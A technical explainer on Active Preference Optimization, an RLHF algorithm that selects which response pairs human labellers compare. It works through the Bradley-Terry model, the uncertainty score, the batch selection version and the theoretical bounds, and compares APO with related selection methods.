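# Active Preference Optimization: choosing which comparisons to label in RLHF

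## Background: preference labels on a limited budget

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate a reward from people's choices between responses and train a language model on it. Each choice, or label, costs money and requires someone's attention. Active Preference Optimization (APO) is an RLHF algorithm for choosing which pairs of responses people should compare when the budget covers only T labelled comparisons.

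Most RLHF algorithms pick prompts uniformly at random from a pool, as Das, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, which introduced APO. APO instead sends labellers the comparisons where the reward is most uncertain given the data gathered so far. The idea comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own training examples. Statisticians call this problem sequential experimental design, the name Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians.

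### The RLHF pipeline

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

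RLHF is one way to turn such a model into an assistant. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made from GPT-3 at OpenAI. Split finely enough to show where APO fits, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. The result is the SFT policy, a policy being a rule that produces a response to any prompt. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
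2. **Candidate responses.** The SFT policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a further set.
3. **Labels.** A person reads the responses to a prompt and marks which is better. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for its labelling work.
4. **Reward model.** The developers fit a model that gives every response a score, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts.
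5. **Policy optimization.** A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the SFT policy towards high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, since a policy that drifts too far can exploit mistakes in the reward model. This step needs prompts but no further labels.

The labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

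APO adds a selection step between steps 2 and 3. Developers usually draw prompts at random, generate a pair of responses to each and send every pair to the labellers. APO first scores the available prompts and pairs, then sends only the highest-scoring ones to the labellers. It uses the returned labels to help choose the next pairs. The PPO stage is unchanged.

The algorithm therefore saves labels but not computation, because it needs the candidate responses before it can score them. This is useful when labels are the scarce resource, which Das and colleagues argue is often the case because high-quality preferences require some expertise from labelers.

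RLHF is now one part of post-training. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers. Preference labels are used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to write a test for. APO concerns the part of training that uses these labels.

### From choices to rewards

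Das and colleagues treat labelling as a contextual bandit problem, a standard model in which a learner sees a context, takes an action and receives feedback. The prompt x is the context and a response a is an action. Each query is a triplet (x, a, a′) of a prompt and two responses to it. The label y is 1 if the labeller prefers a and 0 if they prefer a′. Labellers never report numerical rewards or compare responses to different prompts.

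To get from choices to rewards, the paper uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r*(x, a), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, a′)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a has reward 2 and a′ has reward 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a labeller prefers a 73% of the time and picks the worse response the other 27%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, so we can infer the differences between rewards from labellers' choices, but not their absolute level. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 5 gives more than 99%, and labelling such a pair adds very little information because the outcome was almost certain beforehand.

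The BTL model also assumes that all labellers share one reward function. Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the estimated reward. APO makes the same assumption and chooses comparisons without considering which annotator will label them.

A second assumption gives the rewards a simple form. Das and colleagues take them to be linear:

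r*(x, a) = φ(x, a)ᵀθ*

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d known, fixed numbers, called features, which represent the prompt and response together. Learning the reward means estimating θ*, a list of d unknown weights. In practice the features can come from the inner layers of a language model, and then d is large. Liu and colleagues give 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Mistral 7B.

With linear rewards, the labeller prefers a with probability σ(zᵀθ*), which depends on the two responses only through their feature difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′). For example, suppose there are two features, with φ(x, a) = (0.8, 0.1) and φ(x, a′) = (0.2, 0.3), so that z = (0.6, −0.2). If θ* = (1.25, −1.25), then zᵀθ* = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the labeller prefers a with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%, as in the earlier case.

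The learner does not know θ* and estimates it by maximum likelihood, that is, by finding the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. This amounts to minimizing the log-loss, which sums over all labelled comparisons s:

L(θ) = −Σ [ yₛ log σ(zₛᵀθ) + (1 − yₛ) log(1 − σ(zₛᵀθ)) ]

In the toy case, the loss at the true weights is 0.31 if the labeller picks a and 1.31 if the labeller picks a′. Minimizing this loss is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. The problem is convex if the set of allowed weights is convex, so standard methods can solve it.

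The choice of comparisons matters because each label's term in the loss depends on θ only through the product zᵀθ. A label therefore gives information about the weights along the direction of z, and none about directions orthogonal to it. A thousand labels on pairs with nearly the same z leave θ* almost as uncertain as before in those orthogonal directions, however accurate the labellers are.

### How realistic are linear rewards?

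The assumption is common in theoretical work. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses it and cites Das and colleagues among its precedents. Das and colleagues justify it by how engineers build reward models. Engineers usually remove the top layer of a language model, leaving an encoder that turns text into numbers, and add a new linear layer that outputs the score. If they train only that last layer, the reward is exactly linear in fixed features.

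Das and colleagues concede that in practice "one needs to train the encoder". Liu and colleagues likewise describe engineers training the parameters end to end. The defence therefore covers the form of the reward model but not how people train it. Training the encoder changes φ, which changes the feature difference of every pair, including those already labelled. A record of which directions the labels have covered then starts to go out of date. Das and colleagues respond to this objection with a second algorithm, APO-Gen, which does not assume linear rewards, though their experiments use the linear-style uncertainty score. The abstract of *ActiveDPO*, a later method for selecting preference data, lists linear rewards among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work.

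### The suboptimality gap

After T labels the learner has an estimate of the reward, and its policy π_T answers each prompt with the response that scores highest under that estimate. Das and colleagues judge the policy by its suboptimality gap:

R(T) = maxₓ maxₐ [ r*(x, a) − r*(x, π_T(x)) ]

In words, the gap is the largest amount of true reward the policy loses on any prompt, compared with the best available response. If a policy answers 9,999 prompts perfectly and loses 0.8 on the ten-thousandth, its gap is 0.8, although its average loss is 0.00008. This worst-case measure may suit a developer who cares about rare but serious failures, but one who cares about average quality may find it too severe. The difference between worst-case and average loss greatly affects how to interpret the paper's negative result about uniform sampling.

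The gap also describes a policy that always picks the top-scoring response. PPO produces a more conservative policy because it penalizes departures from the SFT policy, so a guarantee about the gap does not directly apply to a model trained with PPO.

The best response to a prompt is the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for the option that beats every other option head to head. With BTL rewards, a Condorcet winner always exists, ties aside, because the response with the highest reward has a better than even chance of beating any other. Without a single underlying reward, there may be no Condorcet winner, since A can be preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from pairwise comparisons, reports a real ranking dataset with no Condorcet winner.

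Das and colleagues contrast their target, the Condorcet winner, with the Borda winner, the option with the best average chance against a randomly chosen rival, which an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues used. They call the Borda winner a weaker competitor and write that the Condorcet winner is always the Borda winner, but not the reverse. That is not true in general, as a counterexample in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* shows. One option beats every other 51% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to the first and always beats the rest. The first is the Condorcet winner, but with several options the second is the Borda winner. Under the BTL model, however, the two always coincide, because a higher reward improves a response's chances against every rival. APO's target is therefore no harder than the Borda winner in the setting where the paper proves its main results.

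Regret, the more familiar measure in bandit problems, adds up the reward lost in every round during learning. It suits a system that serves users as it learns, such as a website testing headlines, where each bad choice matters. The gap, by contrast, depends only on the final policy. If a learner shows labellers 1,000 pairs of poor responses, each 0.5 below the best, its regret is large, but the final policy may still have a gap of zero.

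The two aims can conflict. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved for a finite number of options that the smaller a learner's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its final error. A learner that always chooses the option that seems safest learns too little about the others. Labelling for RLHF normally happens before release, so bad responses in the labelling queue harm nobody, and the gap seems the better fit. Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, bound regret instead. Their learner decides whether to request a label but doesn't control which prompts arrive.

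### Versions of the paper, and other methods called APO

The first preprint appeared on 16 February 2024 under the title *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization*. It included the algorithm, a negative result about uniform sampling and an upper bound on APO's gap. A June 2024 revision gave the paper its present title, and that year Das and colleagues presented the work at TF2M, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The final version came out in 2025 at ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference. It added a lower bound that holds for any way of choosing comparisons and experiments comparing APO with two earlier selection methods.

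The central claim also became more cautious. The first abstract states that choosing prompts at random "leads to" a policy with a constant gap, but the final abstract states only that it "could lead to" one when the budget is small. The later wording fits the proof better because the proof constructs one unfavourable case.

At least three other methods for training language models share the abbreviation APO. Of these four, only the method by Das and colleagues selects which comparisons to label.

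- **Anchored Preference Optimization** changes the training loss. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed a family of losses that control whether the probability of the winning answer, and that of the losing one, should rise or fall, where a common earlier loss fixes only the difference between the two changes.
- **Accelerated Preference Optimization**, by He, Yuan and Gu (2024), adds momentum to repeated rounds of preference training, so that each update to the policy goes somewhat further in the direction of the last change.
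- **Adversarial Preference Optimization** trains the policy and the reward model against each other. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the language model trains to raise its scores while the reward model trains to score reference answers above the language model's own, which lets the reward model adapt to the changing outputs without new annotation.

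## How APO chooses the next comparison

Each label is informative only along its feature difference z, so APO uses a d × d matrix to record how much the labels so far have revealed in each direction. It then queries the comparison that this record covers least. Das and colleagues present two versions of APO. They analyse Algorithm 1 mathematically and run Algorithm 2 on language models.

### One label at a time

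Algorithm 1 starts with every estimated weight at zero. It then repeats four steps until the budget of T labels runs out:

1. For every prompt x and every pair of responses a and a′, compute the uncertainty score b(x, a, a′) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the record matrix.
2. Send the triplet with the highest score to the labeller.
3. Refit the weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood, which gives a new estimate θ̂.
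4. Rebuild H from the past feature differences and the new estimate.

The matrix has the form

H = Σ σ̇(zₛᵀθ̂) zₛzₛᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over past comparisons s. Each product zₛzₛᵀ is a d × d matrix that adds weight in the direction of zₛ. The term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, makes H invertible before any labels arrive. The factor σ̇ is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted reward difference. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first response. The slope is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.197 for a reward difference of 1 and only 0.0066 for a difference of 5. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome therefore adds about one thirty-eighth as much to H as an even one.

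A high score marks a direction that the labels cover poorly. For example, suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has 100 labels on evenly matched pairs, all with z = (1, 0). The first diagonal entry of H is then 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, and the second is 1. Another pair with z = (1, 0) scores 1/√26 ≈ 0.20, while a pair with z = (0, 1) scores 1, so APO chooses the second pair. If the predicted reward difference for those 100 pairs were 5 instead, the first entry would be only 1.66, and another pair with z = (1, 0) would still score 0.78. So a high score can mean that a direction has few labels, or that it has many labels that each gave little information.

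Apart from the λI term, H is the second derivative of the log-loss. Das and colleagues describe it as a confidence ellipsoid around the true weights that shrinks in the directions the learner explores. In logistic regression, the inverse of H approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the score is roughly the standard error of the estimated reward difference between the two responses.

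APO searches over prompts as well as responses, and Das and colleagues call the choice of prompt crucial. The suboptimality gap depends on the worst prompt, so it makes sense to query the most uncertain comparison in the whole pool.

APO's score measures uncertainty about a reward difference, but it leaves out the slope at the candidate pair, which also affects how much information a label would bring. If we measure information by the growth in the determinant of H, the best next query maximizes the squared score multiplied by that slope. APO maximizes the score alone, so it can pick a pair whose outcome is nearly certain. It also favours long feature differences, since doubling z doubles the score. Its first query is the pair with the longest z.

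After the last round, Algorithm 1 averages its estimates θ̂₁ to θ̂_T, and the final policy picks the response with the highest reward under that average. Early estimates, which rest on few labels, count as much as late ones. Averaging is convenient for the proof, which bounds the estimation error round by round. Including the starting estimate of zero doesn't change the top response, because it scales all predicted rewards down by the same factor.

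### Labelling in batches

Algorithm 1 would be slow on a language model. It searches all possible responses, refits after every label and reweights every past comparison whenever the estimate moves. Algorithm 2 starts instead from a fixed pool of prompts with ready-made response pairs, and replaces H with an unweighted matrix:

V = Σ zₛzₛᵀ + λI

At the start of each batch, APO scores every pair in the pool by √(zᵀV⁻¹z) and sends the B highest-scoring pairs for labelling together. It then uses their feature differences to update V and updates the weights by gradient descent on the log-loss. When the budget runs out, the reward model uses the latest weight estimate rather than the average, and PPO trains the SFT policy on that reward.

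Das and colleagues chose V because new comparisons simply add to it, which saves computation and memory. They say in their 2024 text that changing the matrix does not affect their theoretical result, but that remark does not cover the batches, the use of the last estimate or PPO. But dropping the weights loses information. In the earlier case of 100 nearly certain comparisons, a further pair with z = (1, 0) scores 0.78 under H but only 0.10 under V, where the direction counts as well covered.

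Batching has a separate cost. Suppose V starts as the identity and the pool holds three candidates:

| Candidate | Score at the start | Score after querying z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 |
| z₂ = (0.8, 0.1) | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| z₃ = (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One-at-a-time selection takes z₁, updates V and then takes z₃. Batch selection of two comparisons uses only the starting scores, so it takes z₁ and z₂, which point in nearly the same direction. After that batch, z₃ still scores 0.797, almost as much as before. One-at-a-time selection lowers the largest remaining score to 0.707 with the same number of labels.

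In their experiments, Das and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, so V starts far smaller than the identity. The three starting scores are then about 316, 255 and 253. Querying z₁ cuts its score to 1 and that of z₂ to 32, while z₃ stays at 253. A batch of two would still include z₁ and z₂, although the second label would be much less useful than one on z₃. With λ this small, one-at-a-time selection mostly picks the pair with the largest component outside the directions already covered. This phase can last for hundreds of labels, even with the smallest GPT-2 as the encoder.

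The pseudocode prevents repeated pairs within a batch but not between batches. But once a pair has a label, its score stays below 1, so repeats are unlikely while other directions remain uncovered.

None of these calculations used a label. V contains only feature differences, which the developer can compute in advance if the encoder is fixed, as Das and colleagues note in the 2024 text. The developer could therefore compute the whole order of queries in Algorithm 2 before any labeller answers a question. Because the answers change the reward model but not the next batch, the developer could send all T comparisons to many labellers at once.

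The algorithm could avoid near-duplicates in a batch by updating V after each pick instead of after each batch. It would then put z₁ and z₃ in the same batch of two, but it would have to rescore the pool for every pick.

Algorithm 1 uses the labels to choose queries, because the slopes in H depend on the estimate θ̂. The query order in Algorithm 2 would also depend on the labels if engineers trained the encoder between batches, because that would change every z.

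### Other rules for choosing comparisons

APO's closest predecessor picks one of the two responses at random. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, estimate each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, with an upper and a lower confidence bound. Their rule, AE-Borda, picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. It then pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with an opponent drawn uniformly at random, so that each label is an unbiased observation of that response's chance of beating a random rival.

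This rule ignores uncertainty about responses that cannot be the best. Suppose a prompt has a good response with bounds of 0.6 and 0.7 and a poor one with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. The prompt's score is the highest upper bound, 0.7, minus the highest lower bound, 0.6. That is only 0.1, even though the poor response has a wide interval. APO does not ignore this uncertainty, so it may use labels to tell two bad responses apart. Those labels may still be useful, because all responses share the same reward weights. APO-Gen, the version for general preference models, does discard responses that the data show to be inferior.

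Das and colleagues argue that comparing the chosen response with a random opponent reveals little, because a labeller will almost always prefer the chosen one. Mehta and colleagues recognise the same problem with language models, where a random string of tokens is obviously bad. Their language-model version, AE-Borda-DPO, draws the opponent from the SFT policy's responses instead. It estimates the bounds by dropout, running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much its probabilities vary. Another version, AE-DPO, works on ready-made pairs and has no random draw, so the objection does not apply to it. Das and colleagues name AE-DPO as their experimental baseline.

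These later versions train the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to preference labels without a separate reward model. A response has a high implied reward if training has made the model more likely to produce it. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) selects comparisons using the model's probabilities and this implied reward. On a Reddit summarization task, its combined rule samples 8,192 prompts and keeps the 2,048 with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over different responses. It then generates a pair of responses for each prompt and sends the 128 pairs with the largest margin, or difference in implied reward, for labelling.

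APO chooses the pairs with the largest margins, where the model is most certain, to catch confident mistakes, because DPO weights each labelled pair by how wrong the model was. For a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the labeller disagrees with the model and 0.05 if the labeller agrees. A pair with no margin has a weight of 0.5 either way. The rule therefore depends on the model being overconfident. If its probabilities were accurate, labellers would disagree on only 5% of pairs with a margin of 3, and the average weight would be 0.09. Muldrew and colleagues argue that early in fine-tuning the model is still likely to be wrong often.

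Later comparisons with this method need careful reading. *CoAct* (2026), which proposes another active method for preference learning, describes the margin rule in reverse, as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty.

In ADPO, the practical method from Ji and colleagues, the algorithm requests a label when the margin is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if a person had supplied it. With a threshold of 1.3, one of the values they tested, ADPO requests a label whenever the model gives its favoured response about a 79% chance or less of being preferred. Muldrew and colleagues would send labellers many of the pairs that ADPO labels itself. About a quarter of ADPO's own labels disagreed with the dataset, so the model does make confident mistakes on those pairs.

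The theoretical algorithm by Ji and colleagues is closer to APO. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner pairs a promising response with one drawn uniformly. It computes the same score as Algorithm 2, √(zᵀV⁻¹z), and asks for a label only if the score exceeds a threshold, so the number of labels depends on which prompts arrive. APO ranks the whole pool and takes the highest-scoring comparisons, which lets the developer fix the number of labels in advance.

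APO's score also differs from a margin in that it measures the uncertainty of the estimated reward difference rather than its size. Suppose V started as the identity and the learner has 1,000 labels for pairs with z = (1, 0), from which it estimates a reward difference of 3. APO gives another such pair a score of 0.03 and doesn't select it, because the existing labels already make the estimate precise. The margin is still 3, so the rule by Muldrew and colleagues may select such a pair again.

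### Extending APO to DPO

Das and colleagues suggest in a remark that their approach could also work with DPO. They write the implied reward as

r(x, a) = log π_θ(a | x) − log π_ref(a | x)

where π_θ is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. Suppose π_θ is log-linear, meaning that log π_θ(a | x) equals φ(x, a)ᵀθ minus a normalizing term that is the same for every response to x. That term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses, which leaves zᵀθ minus a known number from the reference policy. The same uncertainty score can therefore choose the comparisons. The weights θ now define the policy itself, and the learner needs neither a reward model nor PPO.

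The condition on the policy is as strong as the linear-reward assumption, because it also requires fixed features. In practice, DPO often changes the features. Ji and colleagues, for example, fine-tune the whole network. Das and colleagues report no experiments on this extension and train APO's policies with PPO.

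## What is proved about uniform sampling and about APO

Das and colleagues prove four theorems about the suboptimality gap, the reward lost on the worst prompt. One gives a case where uniform sampling fails, one gives a limit that applies to every selection rule, and two give upper bounds on the gaps of APO and APO-Gen.

### A rare prompt that uniform sampling misses

Theorem 1 covers a learner that draws prompts uniformly at random, chooses which two responses to compare, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then picks the top-scoring response. By this theorem, when the label budget T is far below the number of prompts N, there is a problem on which the learner very probably has a gap that extra labels do not reduce.

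The proof constructs such a problem with two features. Every prompt has two responses, a and a′. All the prompts except one have the feature difference (1, 0). The remaining prompt has the feature difference (−1/2, √3/2), which points 120 degrees away. The true weights θ* = α(1/2, √3/2) lie halfway between these directions, so a has a higher reward than a′ by α/2 on every prompt. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes the labels almost free of noise.

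Take N = 10,000 and T = 500. Then α is about 18.4, the reward difference is 9.2 everywhere, and a labeller prefers a with probability 0.9999. Uniform sampling now goes wrong as follows:

1. All 500 draws miss the odd prompt with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951.
2. Given that, all 500 labels favour a with the same probability, so both events happen together with probability of about 0.905.
3. Every label then pushes the first weight up, and no label pushes the second weight in a way that could offset this. The proof limits the weight vector to length α, so the best fit is (18.4, 0).
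4. On the odd prompt this fit predicts a reward difference of −9.2. The policy picks a′ and loses 9.2.

APO avoids the mistake because it queries the odd prompt by its second label, whatever the first label was. All feature differences have length 1, so every pair ties for the first query. If APO picks an ordinary prompt first, the record matrix H grows in the direction (1, 0), which lowers the score of the ordinary prompts more than that of the odd one, so APO queries the odd prompt next. If both labels favour a, which happens with probability 0.9998, the best fit lies halfway between the two directions and equals θ*. Algorithm 1 averages in its early estimates, so its final policy needs a budget of four labels, again with favourable answers, to get both kinds of prompt right. The batch version could fill its first batch with ordinary prompts, but its second batch would include the odd one.

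The very large rewards serve a technical purpose. If one of the 500 labels had favoured a′, the best fit would put the first weight near 6.2 and leave the second undetermined, because no label on an ordinary prompt depends on it. A learner that chose the shortest of the best-fitting weight vectors would still get the odd prompt wrong.

The policy is right on 9,999 of the 10,000 prompts, so its average loss is 9.2/10,000, or less than 0.001. The negative result for uniform sampling therefore depends on the worst-case measure. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), another version of the one-pass reward modeling paper, cites the result as a reason to select prompts actively. But that paper defines its own gap as an average over prompts, and by that measure the example shows almost no harm if all prompts are equally common.

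The example also depends on a pool full of duplicates. A developer who removed prompts with identical feature differences would have two prompts left and could label both. The failure also becomes less likely as the budget approaches the size of the pool. After 10,000 random draws, the chance of having drawn the odd prompt is 63%.

### What no selection rule can beat

Theorem 2 states that for any way of choosing T comparisons, there is a problem on which the expected gap is at least of order d/√T, where d is the number of features. The bound covers learners that use every past label to choose the next query.

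In the hard problems, each response is a list of d entries, each either +1/2 or −1/2, and this list is also the response's feature vector. Each true weight is either +1/√T or −1/√T. In the best response, every entry has the same sign as the corresponding weight, so the learner has to find d signs.

Two of these problems can differ only in the sign of one weight. Flipping that sign changes the reward difference between any two responses by at most 2/√T, so a single label gives very little information about which problem is the real one. Das and colleagues measure how well the labels can separate the two problems using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Over all T labels it is at most 1/2, however the learner picks its queries. The learner therefore gets that sign wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over the two problems. The same argument works for every weight, so on at least one problem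 the expected number of wrong signs is at least 0.15d. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by an amount proportional to 1/√T, so the total loss is of order d/√T.

The hard problem's weights shrink as the budget T grows, so the theorem doesn't imply that the gap on a fixed problem must fall this slowly. In the example with the odd prompt, APO's gap reaches zero after a few labels.

Das and colleagues call this the first lower bound for general active-learning algorithms in this setting. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues had already reported a lower bound for the same worst-prompt gap in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024). Their learner, ODPO, chooses all its comparisons before any labels arrive, so Das and colleagues can claim priority at most for learners that adapt to the labels. Scheid and colleagues also prove an upper bound for ODPO that matches their lower bound up to constants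 and logarithmic factors. This suggests that, when rewards are small, a fixed list of well-chosen queries can achieve the best worst-case rate, and waiting for answers between queries cannot improve it.

### The upper bound for APO

Theorem 3 assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that the true weights have length at most S. It also requires the weights to sum to zero, which makes them identifiable. With probability at least 1 − δ, Algorithm 1 then satisfies

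R(T) ≤ C S^(3/2) √[ (d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)) · log(1 + T/(λκd)) · κd/T ]

where C is a constant. Leaving out the logarithms and S, this is d√(κ/T). The rate matches Theorem 2 in both d and T but has an extra factor √κ.

The proof has four steps. For any prompt, let z be the feature difference between the best response and the one the policy picks. The loss on this prompt is then zᵀθ*.

1. **Optimality of the final policy.** The policy picks the response that scores highest under the averaged estimate θ̄, so zᵀθ̄ cannot be positive. The loss is therefore at most zᵀ(θ* − θ̄), which is the average over rounds of zᵀ(θ* − θ̂ₜ).
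2. **Cauchy-Schwarz.** This inequality bounds each term by the uncertainty score of z in that round multiplied by the error of the estimate, measured with H. A separate lemma keeps the error below S^(3/2)√d, up to constants and logarithms.
3. **The selection rule.** In every round APO queries the pair with the highest score in the pool, so the score of z is at most the score of the queried pair. The bound no longer depends on the prompt and therefore holds for the worst one.
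4. **The elliptic potential lemma.** Scores fall as labels accumulate. To use the lemma, the proof replaces H with an unweighted matrix, which costs a factor √κ. The lemma then limits the sum of the squared scores to order d log T. The average score is therefore at most of order √(κd/T), again up to logarithms, and multiplying by the error from step 2 gives d√(κ/T).

Uniform sampling fails at step 3 because a random query can have a low score while uncertainty about another prompt in the pool remains high. Nothing then limits the loss on that prompt.

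The 2024 text states the elliptic potential lemma without a condition it needs, namely that the starting matrix isn't too small. Adding the condition changes factors that depend on S, but not the order in d and T.

### How large kappa gets

Kappa (κ) is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over all allowed weights and all pairs in the pool. It cannot be below 4, because the sigmoid's slope is never above 1/4. Li and colleagues give an explicit upper limit, which for features of length at most 1 is

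κ ≤ 2 + e^(2S) + e^(−2S)

| S | Largest reward difference | Limit on κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 405 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 148 |

To keep the bound constant, T must grow in proportion to κ. Moving from S = 1 to S = 5 therefore takes about 2,300 times as many labels, or about 290,000 times as many if we include the bound's S^(3/2) factor.

In the example with the odd prompt, S is 18.4 and κ is about 10⁸. With 500 labels, d√(κ/T) is about 890, but no policy can lose more than 9.2. The bound would fall below 9.2 only with nearly five million labels. So Theorem 3 doesn't explain why APO succeeds in that example, and the explanation has to come from the direct calculation.

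The bound is also too loose for a developer to use in setting a labelling budget for a language model, though it does describe how the gap scales. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, S = 1 and T = 10,000 labels, d√(κ/T) is about 24, while the largest possible gap is 2. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound does not fall below 2 until T passes about 1.4 million.

Das and colleagues believe the factor √κ is unavoidable and conjecture that the lower bound could rise to order d√(κ/T). In logistic bandits, where the learner is judged on probabilities, the best algorithms have almost removed κ from the main term. APO's gap is measured in rewards, which are harder to recover than probabilities. A reward difference of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%, so telling them apart takes many labels.

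The conjecture may be false for large budgets. A good policy picks a response nearly as good as the best one, so a comparison between the two falls where the sigmoid is steep. κ, by contrast, reflects the most lopsided pair in the pool. A learner that could find the close pairs early and concentrate on them might avoid the dependence on κ in the main term.

Li and colleagues obtain the same order, d√(κ/T), for their averaged gap with much less computation. Their algorithm updates its estimate with each new label instead of refitting to all past labels. Its running time grows in proportion to T, compared with T² log T for APO, and its storage does not grow with T.

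### Comparison with AE-Borda

Mehta and colleagues also bound the reward lost on the worst prompt. With linear rewards, this loss for AE-Borda is at most of order L₁ d log T/√T, where the constant L₁ converts a loss in Borda score (the chance of beating a random rival) into a loss in reward. L₁ has the same role as κ, so APO's √κ is an improvement. At κ = 22,000, the factor falls from 22,000 to 148.

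Unlike APO's guarantee, AE-Borda's also assumes that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same class of smooth functions. If that class is linear, the assumption generally fails under the BTL model, because the sigmoid is curved. For example, if a prompt has three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 5, their Borda scores are about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83. The first unit of reward adds 0.16 to the score, while each of the next four adds only about 0.10 on average, so the score is not linear in the reward.

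Giving every prompt-response pair its own feature would satisfy the assumption but make d very large. The example with 10,000 prompts and two responses each would need 20,000 features instead of the two that APO uses.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than usual. They checked it numerically on 1,000 random reward functions for each of several input sizes, using a standard measure of function complexity. The Borda score was simpler than the reward in 89% of cases with one-dimensional prompts and responses, and in all cases with larger inputs. Without a prompt variable, it was simpler in only 16% of cases. The assumption may therefore be mild for flexible function classes, but it is still restrictive for linear ones.

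The choice between Borda and Condorcet winners does not affect this comparison, since the two coincide under the BTL model.

### APO-Gen and general preferences

APO-Gen drops the assumption that a hidden reward explains people's choices. It starts from a class of functions f(x, a, a′), each giving the probability that a beats a′ on prompt x. One function in the class must be the true one, and each prompt must have a Condorcet winner. Das and colleagues describe each round as follows:

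- The learner fits a function to the labels by least squares and keeps every function whose predictions on past queries are close to that fit.
- The uncertainty score of a pair is the largest disagreement between any two of the remaining functions.
- The learner discards a response if another beats it even after allowing for the uncertainty. When a prompt has only one response left, the prompt leaves the pool.
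- It then queries the remaining pair with the highest score.

After T labels, the policy picks at random among the remaining responses. The policy's gap is the probability that the best response beats the chosen one, minus 1/2.

Theorem 4 bounds this gap by order √(log 𝒩 · d_E/T), up to logarithmic factors. The covering number 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. The eluder dimension d_E is roughly the length of the longest series of queries in which the earlier answers never determine the next one.

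For the BTL model the bound becomes κd/√T, which is worse than Theorem 3 by a factor of √κ. This more general bound is looser because the proof of Theorem 3 uses a special property of the sigmoid that limits how fast its slope can change. The two gaps are also in different units, probability and reward, but converting between them changes small gaps by a factor of only about four. APO-Gen also applies to other models, such as Thurstone's, which uses the normal distribution instead of the sigmoid.

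The generality also requires more computation. For every pair in the pool, the learner has to search the remaining functions for the two that differ most on that pair. This search seems impractical for a class as large as the functions a neural network can represent.

### The objection to worst-case bounds

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that APO has the wrong target. A guarantee of order d/√T is the same for easy and hard problems, so it doesn't improve when a learner exploits easy structure. They also object that the gap depends only on the top response. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first but reverses the other two has a gap of zero. That error matters because PPO trains on the scores of all the responses the policy produces, including mediocre ones.

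Their main objection is that APO's uncertainty score doesn't account for whether the better response is already clear. Suppose the learner estimates a reward difference of 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the sign of the difference is settled. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better. APO queries the first pair because its interval is wider, although the answer would not change which response the model ranks higher.

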